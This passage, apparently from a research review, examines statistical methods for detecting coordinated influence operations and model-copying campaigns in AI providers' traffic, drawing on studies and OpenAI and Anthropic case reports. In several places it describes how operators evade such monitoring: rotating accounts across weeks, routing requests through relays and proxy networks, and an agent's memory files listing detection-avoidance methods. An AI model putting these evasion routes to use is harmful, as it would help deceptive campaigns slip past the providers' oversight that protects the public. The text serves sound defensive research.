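The sum works much better if clustering has already isolated the campaign. If the operator's shared brief puts its 50 accounts in a cluster with only 50 ordinary ones, about 32 of the 100 will score above 0.3, compared with 5 expected if all were ordinary. Either the sum or the scan should detect that excess. For a campaign with a distinctive brief, good grouping probably matters more than the choice of statistic.

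The stateful monitor does not produce a p-value. Brown and colleagues tune its thresholds on held-out data, so the thresholds suit similar traffic, but a provider can't tell from them how often a particular alarm would occur by chance. Benign coordination can also trigger a review. Thirty students doing the same persuasive writing exercise may well form a cluster with many moderate scores. If they all paste the same prompt into a new conversation, removing duplicates leaves one entry, much like collapsing a block to one p-value, but if they reword it, each version counts separately. The reviewing model then has to recognise the exercise as homework. It can use the text to do this, whereas a scan uses only p-values.

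### From a distorted distribution to accounts

Guo and colleagues work with product ratings on Amazon, not chat logs. Their method compares the distribution of a block of consecutive ratings for one product with that of the product's earlier ratings, ignoring who wrote them. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For example, moving a fifth of the ratings from four stars to five gives a distance of 0.2.

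Guo and colleagues subtract the distance expected by chance, so the result can be positive or negative. Raw distances are never negative, and even a random sample from the earlier ratings would usually differ somewhat from them. If the method added up raw distances, any busy account would eventually look suspicious. In a simulation without manipulation, the uncorrected distance averaged 0.045 per period, while the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero.

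The method fixes this evidence for every block before it looks at any accounts. It then gives each account the total

*S* = sum over blocks of (the account's number of ratings in the block × the block's evidence).

Each rating of a product in the same block counts equally as evidence against the account that made it, even if that account is innocent, so an account stands out only if it repeatedly appears in distorted blocks.

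### The effect of reusing accounts

For the main experiment, Guo and colleagues chose 2,000 household products at random. For each product, they took a block of 30 ratings and replaced six of the lower ones with five stars. They assigned the 12,000 planted ratings to invented accounts and varied how many ratings each account supplied, while keeping the ratings fixed. They measured a block's evidence as the change in its distance that the planted ratings caused.

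The table compares the invented accounts with those of real reviewers of the same products. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented account scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ratings per planted account | Planted accounts | ROC-AUC, evidence score | ROC-AUC, number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
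| 1 | 12,000 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 750 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

An account's average evidence grows in proportion to its number of ratings, from 0.076 for one to about 1.2 for sixteen. The random variation grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of ratings if the blocks are independent, so the planted accounts separate from the rest as ratings accumulate. The separation is slow because the planted ratings made the distribution look more unusual in only 64% of blocks. In the others, the extra five-star ratings mostly brought the block closer to the product's usual distribution.

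The rise from 0.500 to 0.797 does not show that the evidence score adds anything to a simple count of activity. The real reviewers appeared about once each in these blocks, so counting ratings separates the planted accounts almost perfectly once they have at least two ratings each. Guo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive for this reason and because nobody has checked that the real reviewers were honest.

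The second experiment removes the difference in activity by giving each planted account a *clean twin*. The twin has the same number of ratings, on the same products and at the same positions and times, but they come from the original data, without the planted ratings. Counting ratings now gives a ROC-AUC of exactly 0.500, while the evidence score gives 0.744 with eight ratings per account. Each account differs from its twin only in whether the data was manipulated, so the manipulation must have caused the difference in scores.

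A provider never has a clean version of its own history, so Guo and colleagues also ranked the planted accounts in a single stream with about 1.68 million real ones. Finding half of the 1,500 planted accounts meant inspecting about 5,144 accounts, of which roughly one in seven was planted. Ranking by number of ratings meant inspecting only 907, because few real reviewers had written eight reviews in the scored blocks. But ranking by number of ratings would fail against an operator who keeps each account's activity ordinary. The median planted account scored higher than about 93% of real accounts with exactly eight ratings, which is useful for setting priorities but weak grounds for a ban.

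### Accounts used only once

In the first row of the table, the operator uses each account once. The distortion is the same size as in the other rows, but the evidence score ranks accounts no better than chance. Guo and colleagues exclude such operators from the method's scope, along with operators whose accounts a platform cannot link from one use to the next.

The same would happen with the energy-price accounts. In the first week of the campaign, the provider can see that too many accounts score above 0.3, but it has to count this evidence equally against everyone who wrote about the topic. If the same 50 accounts later appear in distorted weeks on several other topics, their totals will rise above those of ordinary users. If the operator opens 50 new accounts each time, the provider may detect every wave without learning which accounts to act on.

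However, an operator who uses each account only once needs 12,000 accounts to plant the same 12,000 ratings, compared with 750 if each account is used sixteen times. How much the need for extra accounts deters an operator depends on how hard the provider makes it to open one.

Reuse alone doesn't guarantee identification either. In a simulation where campaign and ordinary accounts were equally active, the score separated them perfectly when the campaign ran in a fifth of all periods. When it ran in every period, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.507, close to chance. The distribution was still visibly distorted, but ordinary accounts were active during the distortion as often as campaign accounts were. An operator who works steadily on one topic could similarly hide among that topic's regular users.

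Other evidence may help in these cases. Guo and colleagues tested a mixed population in which some planted accounts entered distorted blocks and others repeatedly acted in the same teams without distorting anything. The ROC-AUC was 0.624 for the distribution evidence alone, 0.750 for a count of repeated joint appearances, and 0.874 for the sum of the two standardised scores. But counting repeated joint appearances also requires accounts to be reused, so this combination would not identify accounts that appear only once.

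### How far planted results carry over

Planting a campaign lets researchers change one thing at a time. Brown and colleagues can run both monitors on the same kind of traffic and attribute the difference in results to one monitor's memory of other accounts. Guo and colleagues can keep the manipulation the same and change only the number of accounts that carry it out. Real cases rarely allow either comparison, and labels based on platforms' own takedowns mostly cover operations that platforms already know how to find.

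A detector's absolute performance depends heavily on the surrounding traffic. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted the same kinds of campaign in real messages from Telegram, a messaging service, and in a simulation whose channels were written by a language model. In the real messages, a detector that compares meaning found loud campaigns, even when they mixed English and Russian, but missed quiet ones. In the simulation, every detector failed. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so planted channels that repeated a message no longer stood out. Test traffic more varied than a provider's own would instead overstate a detector's performance.

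The planted accounts can also differ from real ones in ways that make them easier to find. Khilar built campaign accounts from real users' prompts, but each account mixed prompts from many people. Partly for that reason, the best detector ranked populations containing these accounts above ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.88. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that a detector may recognise planted posts by the style of the language model that wrote them instead of by their coordination. A provider whose real users also write with language models could not rely on that clue.

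The false-alarm rate on a provider's real traffic is even harder to learn from such experiments. Brown and colleagues draw benign transcripts at random, which removes benign coordination and drift, just as resampling single messages does. The Amazon data do include real changes over time, and these are large. In later blocks that Guo and colleagues left untouched, the corrected distance averaged 0.104, more than the 0.076 that the planted ratings added elsewhere. The comparison with clean twins cancels this drift, but a provider looking at a single stream would have to distinguish the drift from a campaign.

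A provider could avoid using artificial traffic by planting campaigns in its own logs and counting any alarms in the weeks without planted campaigns as false. But it couldn't be sure that all the other accounts were innocent, so some of those alarms might come from real campaigns that nobody had found.

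## Tests on labelled influence operations

Real operators may use methods that the designers of planted campaigns did not expect. The best public record of real operators' methods comes from Twitter (now X), which in 2018 began publishing the accounts it attributed to state-backed influence operations. Two studies from October 2026 use this record to test p-values for coordination. Both depend on an accurate description of how ordinary accounts behave, as a threshold scan would, though neither runs one.

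### The labels and the control accounts

Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, assembled data on 26 operations attributed to 16 state actors. They added control accounts for each operation, which had posted one of its hashtags on the same day as an operation account. They collected up to 100 posts per control account from those dates, over 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts in total.

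Without control accounts, ordinary similarity is easy to mistake for coordination. An earlier study had reported that thirteen states coordinated their operations with one another. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the analysis with control accounts and found no statistical evidence of such coordination in 197 comparisons. Interactions between accounts from the Egyptian–Emirati and Qatari operations, which had seemed suspiciously frequent, did not differ significantly from those with control accounts (p = 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies).

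### From accounts to pairs

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) notes that campaign accounts on social media may not stand out individually either. Most research there therefore compares pairs of accounts. A *pair p-value* is the probability that two ordinary accounts would be at least as similar as the two being compared.

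A campaign of 50 accounts has 1,225 pairs, so weak evidence accumulates faster across pairs than across the 50 accounts taken separately. But 100,000 accounts have about 5 billion pairs, and pairs that share an account are correlated. The p-values also require a *null model*, an explicit description of how similar two accounts would be without coordination.

### Shuffling the items that accounts share

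*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) measures how much two accounts overlap in the posts they retweet, the hashtags they use and the web pages they link to. For each indicator, the paper lists how often an account used each item and gives rare items more weight. An item used by *n*ⱼ of *N* accounts gets a weight of ln(1 + *N*/*n*ⱼ). The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted lists, which is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if the lists are proportional.

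Silva and colleagues estimate how much similarity chance would produce, starting from a table with one row for each use of an item and columns for the account and the item. Shuffling the item column preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity but breaks any connection between accounts and items. Full shuffles would take too long, so they approximate them by drawing items at random from the table. They simulate 100,000 similarities for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is the share of these that are at least as high as the observed similarity, with the usual 1 added to the numerator and denominator.

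In the Cuban operation's dataset, two pairs of accounts each have a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed similarity cut-off would flag both pairs or neither. But the less active pair has a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair has one above 0.9. Very active accounts use most of the popular hashtags anyway, so they overlap a lot by chance. Under the null model, the median similarity rises from about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each to above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 each.

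These p-values are still not uniform for ordinary pairs. Of roughly 800,000 pairs in the Cuban dataset that shared a hashtag, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01. Chance alone should produce at least 1%, so counting p-values below this threshold would reveal no excess, even though the dataset contains hundreds of operation accounts. This is probably because people have different interests, so most pairs overlap less than random shuffling predicts. But for two strangers who follow the same football club, the p-value will be too small. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model leaves out topics, communities and timing.

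### Eight ways to combine the p-values

Each pair now has up to three p-values, one per indicator, and each account has many partners. Silva and colleagues combine the indicators by taking either the smallest p-value or the product. They then score each account in one of four ways:

- by its most suspicious partner;
- by the product of the values for all its partners;
- by the number of partners with values below 0.05;
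- by *eigenvector centrality*, which also gives an account credit for partners that are themselves well connected.

They tested the eight combinations on nine of the labelled datasets. The table shows the mean ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Account score | Smallest p-value across indicators | Product across indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious partner | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Product over all partners | 0.75 | 0.75 |
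| Number of partners below 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Relying on the most suspicious partner probably works worst because an ordinary account with a thousand partners will have a p-value near 0.001 with one of them by chance. The differences among the other rules are small compared with the differences among operations. Using products at both steps gave the highest mean, with an ROC-AUC of 1.00 for one Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but only 0.60 for one Iranian operation and 0.34 for another. In the last dataset, a random control account looked more coordinated than a random operation account about two-thirds of the time.

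The datasets are also much easier to search than a provider's traffic. Silva and colleagues kept only accounts with at least ten relevant posts and at least ten different items that enough other accounts had also used. About half of the operation accounts met these conditions, compared with fewer than 4% of the control accounts. As a result, operation accounts made up half of the roughly 10,000 accounts that remained, and the test excluded the half of the operation that posted least.

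Silva and colleagues state that neither the combined pair values nor the account scores are calibrated p-values, because they did not correct for multiple testing and the indicators and partners are not independent. The product would be miscalibrated even if the indicators were independent. The product of three independent uniform p-values falls below 0.001 about 3% of the time, not 0.1%, which is why Fisher's method converts the product using a chi-squared distribution. Multiplying over partners makes the miscalibration worse, so an account with 300 partners and an unremarkable value of 0.5 for each gets a score of about 10⁻⁹⁰.

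Such scores can rank accounts for a reviewer, but a provider can't use them to work out how often an alarm would occur when there is no campaign. The ROC-AUC doesn't help with this either, because it depends only on the order of the accounts and every dataset contains an operation.

### Four definitions of chance timing

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) use timing instead of overlap. They check whether two accounts that acted on the same item, such as by reposting the same post, did so unusually close together in time. Earlier studies usually counted joint actions within a fixed time window. Panayiotou (2026) reports in *Setting the clock* that these windows have ranged from seconds to weeks, with no consensus on the right length.

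Iannucci and colleagues compare the timing of two accounts' actions without choosing a time window. For each action by one account, they measure the time until the other next acts on the same item, then average these gaps in both directions. They compare this average with the averages from 100 random versions of the data, so the smallest possible p-value for one item is 1/101. They then use Fisher's method to combine the p-values for the items the pair shares. They repeat this for seven kinds of action, including hashtags, links, replies and reposts.

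The random versions keep what each account did and change only when it did it. Iannucci and colleagues try four null models:

- The *uniform-modality* model spreads an account's actions evenly over the whole period covered by the data for that kind of action.
- The *uniform-account* model spreads them over the period in which that account was active.
- The *account-activity* model keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week.
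- The *item-virality* model redraws the times from those at which all accounts acted on the item.

Suppose two strangers repost a viral post within a minute of each other at eight in the evening, when many other people are reposting it too. This is unremarkable under the item-virality model, but it can look like coordination under the other three. The account-activity model allows for two accounts that share a habit of posting at lunchtime, while the uniform models do not.

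### Detection limits for a hidden group

Iannucci and colleagues also work out how strong the evidence must be before anyone can find a group. They convert each pair p-value into a score, −ln *p* − 1, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary pairs if the null model is right. In a population of *n* accounts, pairs within a campaign of *k* accounts have a higher average score, μ. Statisticians call finding such a group the planted submatrix problem, because the group's scores form a small square of raised values hidden in an *n*-by-*n* table.

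The most thorough test adds up the scores within every possible set of *k* accounts and keeps the largest total. The campaign has *m* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so its expected total is *m*μ. For an ordinary set the total has a standard deviation of √*m*. But there are roughly e^(*k* ln(*n*/*k*)) sets to choose from, and the largest of that many ordinary totals is about √(2*mk* ln(*n*/*k*)). The campaign exceeds it when

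μ > 2√(ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)).

This is the *scan boundary*. For 50 campaign accounts among 100,000, it is about 0.79, which corresponds to a typical pair p-value of 0.29. In the earlier analysis of single accounts, a campaign of this size needed account p-values of about 0.03 even in the most optimistic limit. The evidence from each pair can be much weaker because 50 accounts form 1,225 pairs, although the calculation treats those pairs as independent.

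No computer could run this test, since 100,000 accounts contain about 10¹⁸⁵ sets of 50. Fast tests need a stronger signal. One adds up all the scores in the population. Another uses the largest eigenvalue of the table of scores, which works when μ exceeds √*n*/(*k* − 1). Iannucci and colleagues call detection *easy* if at least one of these two tests should succeed. They call it *impossible* if every test's probabilities of a false alarm and of missing the campaign add up to at least 0.34. Cases in between are *hard*. The table applies their formulas to 50 campaign accounts.

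| Accounts searched | Impossible below | Scan boundary | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

In the large population, a campaign is easy to detect only if a typical pair has a p-value of about 0.006 or lower. If the provider first narrows the search to the 2,000 accounts that wrote about energy prices, a p-value of about 0.27 is enough. Narrowing the search makes many more campaigns computationally feasible to detect, though it barely changes which ones are detectable in principle.

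Combining different kinds of evidence also lowers the limits. If a campaign leaves equally strong and independent traces in *M* kinds of action, adding a pair's scores across them multiplies the signal by *M* and the noise by √*M*. Every limit then falls by a factor of √*M*, or about 2.6 for the seven kinds of action.

The real gain was much smaller. A typical pair in the labelled data had only 1.34 kinds of action in common, and different parts of an operation tended to do different things. With all the p-values combined, 18 to 23 of the 26 operations were easy to detect, depending on the null model, but all of these were already easy to detect from a single kind of action. Combining also made it harder to identify an operation's members, because it averaged the strongest evidence with weaker evidence.

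### What changes with the null model

Iannucci and colleagues measured μ from the labelled accounts in 199 cases, each combining one operation with one kind of action. They then used the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue to pick out a group of accounts and compared it with the labels. The F1 score in the table is high only if most of the group belongs to the operation and the group includes most of the operation's accounts. The figures for control pairs are medians over the cases, and those for operation pairs are means.

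| Null model | Easy cases | Average score, control pairs | Average score, operation pairs | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.055 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.021 | 2.57 | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | 36% | −0.002 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

On the same platform, most operations are easy to detect under one null model, or model of chance synchrony, but most are not under another. A null model that allows for more innocent synchrony brings the average for control pairs closer to the correct value of zero, but it also removes much of the operation's signal, because operators too post at regular hours and react to popular items. A null model that allows for less of it makes the operation stand out, along with many ordinary users.

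The p-values of control pairs show the same trade-off. Iannucci and colleagues fitted curves to these p-values with a parameter λ, which is 1 when the p-values are uniform and lower when small p-values are too common. The median λ was about 0.37 for the uniform models and 0.74 for the account-activity model. If the curve's other parameter is close to 1, about 18% of control pairs that acted on a common item would have p-values below 0.01 under the uniform models, compared with about 3% under the account-activity model.

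Control averages near zero can still cause false alarms when a provider tests a whole population. The averages in the table are small partly because pairs with no item in common count as zero. A population of 10,000 accounts has 50 million pairs, and if the pairs were independent, their total score would have a standard deviation of about 7,100. An average of 0.005 per pair, as in the account-activity model, raises the total by 250,000, or 35 standard deviations. A campaign of 50 accounts with an average score of 0.73 adds only about 900. A test of the total would therefore raise an alarm every week, with or without the campaign.

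The item-virality model comes closest to zero, partly because the datasets contain only a sample of ordinary users. As a result, many posts and links have exactly two users in the data. If each of them acted once, times redrawn from those two moments can never be further apart than the observed times, so the p-value is always 1. This helps explain why the model detected no signal in half of the cases. A provider with complete logs would have this problem less often.

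None of the four models allows for both daily habits and viral items. Iannucci and colleagues suggest combining them in future work, but warn that such a model might count genuine coordination as ordinary behaviour. A provider could instead keep a simple null model and set its cut-off from past weeks, as Khilar did, but the campaign would still have to stand out from the ordinary synchrony that the null model doesn't account for.

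### Significant groups that are not the operation

To check whether a group is real, researchers often shuffle the scores among pairs and see whether equally dense groups appear. Iannucci and colleagues ran this permutation test on the groups they found. Whether or not the group was the influence operation, the result was significant in 91% to 96% of cases, depending on the null model and search method.

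Under the uniform-modality model, six cases fell in the impossible range. The search found a significant group in all six, but none of these groups contained more operation accounts than a random set of the same size could easily contain. Under the account-activity model, 51 cases were impossible. One search method found a significant group in 47 of them, but only 15 of the groups it returned matched the operation better than chance.

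The test does not separate campaigns from ordinary clusters, such as fans, activists or people in the same time zone, because shuffling scores among pairs breaks up both. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all kinds of action, the groups they found had average scores 1.5 to 3.8 times the operation's average, but typically only 4% to 22% of their members were operation accounts. The most tightly coordinated accounts in these datasets were mostly control accounts, which is the benign-coordination barrier Khilar describes.

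The theoretical ranges were more informative than the permutation test. The median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in easy cases, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 in hard and impossible cases. However, placing a case in a range requires μ, which Iannucci and colleagues measured from the labels. A provider can't measure μ for a campaign it hasn't found, so it can only calculate how strong a campaign of a given size would have to be to fall in each range.

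For reposts under the uniform-account model, the method reached a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods on the same operations. The comparison isn't exact, since Iannucci and colleagues told their method how many operation accounts each case contained.

### How the labels flatter detectors

Oddly, the least realistic null models recovered the operations best. Iannucci and colleagues suspect the datasets are partly responsible, because the labelled accounts weren't hiding among the timing patterns of ordinary users. Better-hidden operations may be missing from them because Twitter never found those operations.

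Twitter also says it published only accounts with "clear, verifiable associations" to state-affiliated actors, so the data leaves out commercial and domestic operators without such links, as well as state operations that Twitter suspected but couldn't prove. Twitter identified the accounts partly with proprietary signals, so outside researchers can't tell how much a detector is just relearning Twitter's own criteria.

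Some labels were wrong. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Twitter removed 228 accounts from its Russian dataset after deciding that a network in Venezuela had run them. Researchers at Clemson University said the correction undermined central parts of a Bloomberg article about Russian activity. Such errors matter more for deciding which accounts belong together than for detecting that an operation exists. The labels also apply to whole accounts, so if an operation hijacked an account with years of genuine posts, the dataset attributes those posts to the operation too, as Seckin and colleagues note.

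The control accounts introduce a different bias. The data include the full histories of operation accounts but only individual days for control accounts. Suppose two accounts each repost the same item at a random time during their active period. The chance that they do so within an hour of each other is about 8% if both were active for a single day, but about 1 in 12,000 if both were active for 1,000 days. Under the uniform-account model, a one-hour gap is therefore far more suspicious for two operation accounts than for two control accounts, only because of how researchers collected the data.

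Control accounts chosen through popular hashtags also tend to be very active, and some may be coordinated themselves. Seckin and colleagues give the example of spammers who promote a cryptocurrency. If a detector correctly flagged these accounts as coordinated, they would count as false positives. Some of the dense groups of control accounts may be coordinated too, so the measured precision could be too low.

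Supervised detectors can benefit even more from these differences. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how much an account's behaviour changes over time. Its mean F1 over 32 labelled campaigns was 0.88, compared with 0.53 to 0.76 for three methods based on shared retweets, shared hashtags and synchronised activity. But the classifier was trained on labelled accounts from the same campaign it was tested on, which a provider facing a new campaign would not have. The control accounts also had sparse histories, which the classifier may have used to identify them.

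### From public posts to private prompts

As with Khilar's results, the calibration problem should carry over to a model provider. Reposting should cause less innocent synchrony there, since users don't normally see each other's prompts, but school assignments and company templates partly take its place.

The detection rates are much less likely to carry over. Hashtags, links and reposts can be matched exactly across accounts, but two prompts with the same purpose may have no words in common. A provider would have to compare meanings, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did on Telegram, where quiet campaigns escaped detection. A shuffling test would then need a rule for which prompts count as the same item. Most users would share items if the rule were too broad, and only copied prompts would match if it were too narrow.

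Much of the strongest evidence also arises after the text has left the provider. Under the account-activity model, reposts of the same post had the highest average score of the seven kinds of action, at 1.61. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested detectors on 1,140 Twitter accounts from a botnet that wrote its posts with ChatGPT. Methods based on shared retweets and on synchronised activity both reached an F1 of 0.99, while a method based on hashtags reached 0.34. The language model's provider would not see retweets. It would see when the operator requested the texts, but those times may not show when the posts were published, because an operator can request a week's posts in one morning.

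A provider has private evidence such as devices, payment details and the software that sends the requests. The nearest public equivalent is the app that an account used to post on Twitter. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, added this information to five other indicators in the 26 labelled datasets. They calculated a p-value for each pair of accounts and each indicator by shuffling, corrected for the number of pairs, and scored each account by the largest number of indicators that linked it to any one other account. Adding the app information raised the median ROC-AUC from 0.56 to 0.64. Performance improved in all but one of the 26 operations, but the detector was still far from reliable.

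Pote and colleagues found that shared software can also connect the wrong accounts, because popular apps make many unrelated accounts look similar. In one cluster, a commercial tool for automatic posting linked Russian and Venezuelan accounts from separate operations. A family of apps with nearly identical names appeared in twelve campaigns, probably because different operators rented the same service. A provider that finds 50 accounts behind one piece of software may therefore have found one campaign, several campaigns that use the same supplier, or the supplier's ordinary customers.

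## Case reports from AI companies

AI companies publish reports on some of the campaigns they find in their own traffic. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, where Category One is the lowest and covers content that stays within one community on one platform.

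### What the operators asked ChatGPT for

The accounts in the energy-price example resemble a real cluster that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" in a June 2026 report. That report also covers "Tech and Tariffs", a cluster that attacked US trade and technology policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August 2026, covers accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers "Dark Clark", a Russian operation behind a supposed research centre in Latin America, and "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

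| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Identifying evidence | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments and images about electricity prices | Chinese prompts, VPNs, an uploaded strategy report, matching posts on X | No meaningful breakout |
| Tech and Tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Chinese prompts, VPNs, police terminology, X accounts that promoted one another | One |
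| Burke Institute | Posts promoting the institute's articles | Russian prompts, VPNs, matching posts on five platforms | Low Three |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports to a superior | Russian prompts, VPNs, the content of the reports | Five |
| Bogus Bylines | Editing articles and writing to editors | Persian prompts, VPNs, the seven bylines | Four for articles, Two for comments |

OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts or requests the June and August cases involved. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, gives these figures for the October cases. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thinly the operators spread their requests. The Iranian articles give a hint of the volume. Antoniuk reports nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026, or about three every two weeks.

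Dark Clark is the most difficult case for a threshold scan. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators mostly wrote internal reports, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content. A classifier that looks for propaganda would have found little, and no method of combining scores can recover evidence that the scores didn't capture. Antoniuk adds that the operators also asked for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But much of the centre's published material was apparently original research by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians.

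The internal reports also incriminated the operators, who in one case claimed to have posed as the education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A model that summarises whole conversations, like the one Anthropic uses, might detect such a claim in a single account. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that the case revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

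Routine requests also dilute the evidence in an account's score. The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked for code to automate logins, and for help extracting usernames and removing hyperlinks from text. If a quarter of an account's requests are for comments, and the provider averages the ratings of all its requests, the campaign shifts the account's score a quarter as much as it would if every request were for comments.

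A scan is best suited to campaigns in which many accounts ask for short comments, but these campaigns had the least reach. In the Iranian operation, the articles reached Category Four and the comments only Category Two. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across its 30 cases, where operations that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The ratings are rough, since OpenAI warns that the Dark Clark operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Still, a provider that put all its effort into detecting comment campaigns would probably miss the more influential operations.

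### Many social media accounts, few Claude accounts

In September, Anthropic described nine influence operations that used Claude, and gave the number of Claude accounts in eight of them.

| Operation | Claude accounts | Outlets or social media accounts | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | 1 | A radio station and Telegram channels | Four |
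| Fake news sites run by a French agency | 1 | About 70 sites and 320 X accounts | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | 1 | About 1,000 X accounts | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Campaign for officials of the United Arab Emirates | 1 | About 300 social media accounts | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | 3 | More than 100 channels | Three |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | 4 | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |
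| Iranian opposition group | Not stated | The group's own broadcasters and social media | Two |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | Livestreams on three platforms | Three |

Five of the nine ran from a single Claude account. The French agency used its account to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In such a case, a social network would see hundreds of apparently separate people, although all the model use comes from one very busy customer. Scanning across accounts adds nothing here, and the provider does better to examine that customer's whole history.

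The Bangladeshi operation comes closest to the problem that a scan is meant to solve. One person rotated through 29 accounts to evade limits and detection. They used a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, an average of three or four per account.

A scan would have been more likely to find this operation if more of its accounts were active at the same time. If all 29 were active in the same week among 100,000 accounts, the standardised excess would reach 4 if each had an account p-value of about 0.0005, which is plausible for requests that openly ask for fabricated political news. If only five were active in any one week, each would need a p-value of about 0.000016, more than thirty times smaller. An operator who rotates accounts over time can therefore evade a weekly scan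 even without trying to make the requests look innocent.

The people behind the Iranian opposition campaign shared an AI agent, a program that works through tasks with little supervision, although they did not share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination. The agent's memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and Anthropic found the same instructions in every workspace. Comparing instructions across accounts could reveal that similarity, which account p-values would not reflect.

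### A fixed prompt and a relay

Anthropic reports volume in much more detail for campaigns that copy Claude's abilities. In February, it attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account.

| Company behind the campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
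| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one relay | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

The Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns would affect a scan in opposite ways. Anthropic found that Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. A classifier built to detect this technique can flag each account separately. Any other classifier would still rate the requests alike to the extent that the prompt determines the rating, so the accounts would form a huge block.

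If 3,500 of 100,000 accounts share one p-value between 0 and 0.5, and the rest are ordinary and independent, the standardised excess at that value is at least 11, far above the usual cut-off of about 4. In a population of ten million, the excess still passes 4 if the shared p-value is below about 0.07. The scan would detect this campaign easily, but a legitimate program that added its own fixed prompt for 3,500 customers would produce the same result. Counting accounts with the same prompt as one would remove both alarms.

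Moonshot's relay passed real customers' requests to Claude, while the customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If those customers write like Claude's other users, about 5% of the 5,380 relay accounts, or 269, would have p-values below 0.05, the same share as among ordinary accounts. The scan would then find no excess of low p-values, which is the limit Khilar describes for any monitor that relies on queries alone.

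Small differences in language or subject would not change this much. Even if 10% of the relay accounts had p-values below 0.05, the extra 269 among 100,000 accounts would be only 3.9 standard deviations. The relay could also hide other campaigns. Each of its accounts carried about 56 requests in ten days, possibly from dozens of people, and an average over many people varies less than an average over one person's habits, so fewer relay accounts than usual would have extreme scores. If none had a p-value below 0.05, the total count below that threshold would be 269 lower than expected, and a separate campaign could add that many suspicious accounts without producing an excess.

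Anthropic describes one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy its models with requests from unrelated customers. An influence operator can also hide by buying access through such a network, since it would have no accounts of its own for the provider to count.

### How the companies link accounts

Most of the evidence in these reports ties accounts to an identity, a machine or a published post. For the copying campaigns, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and reports from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

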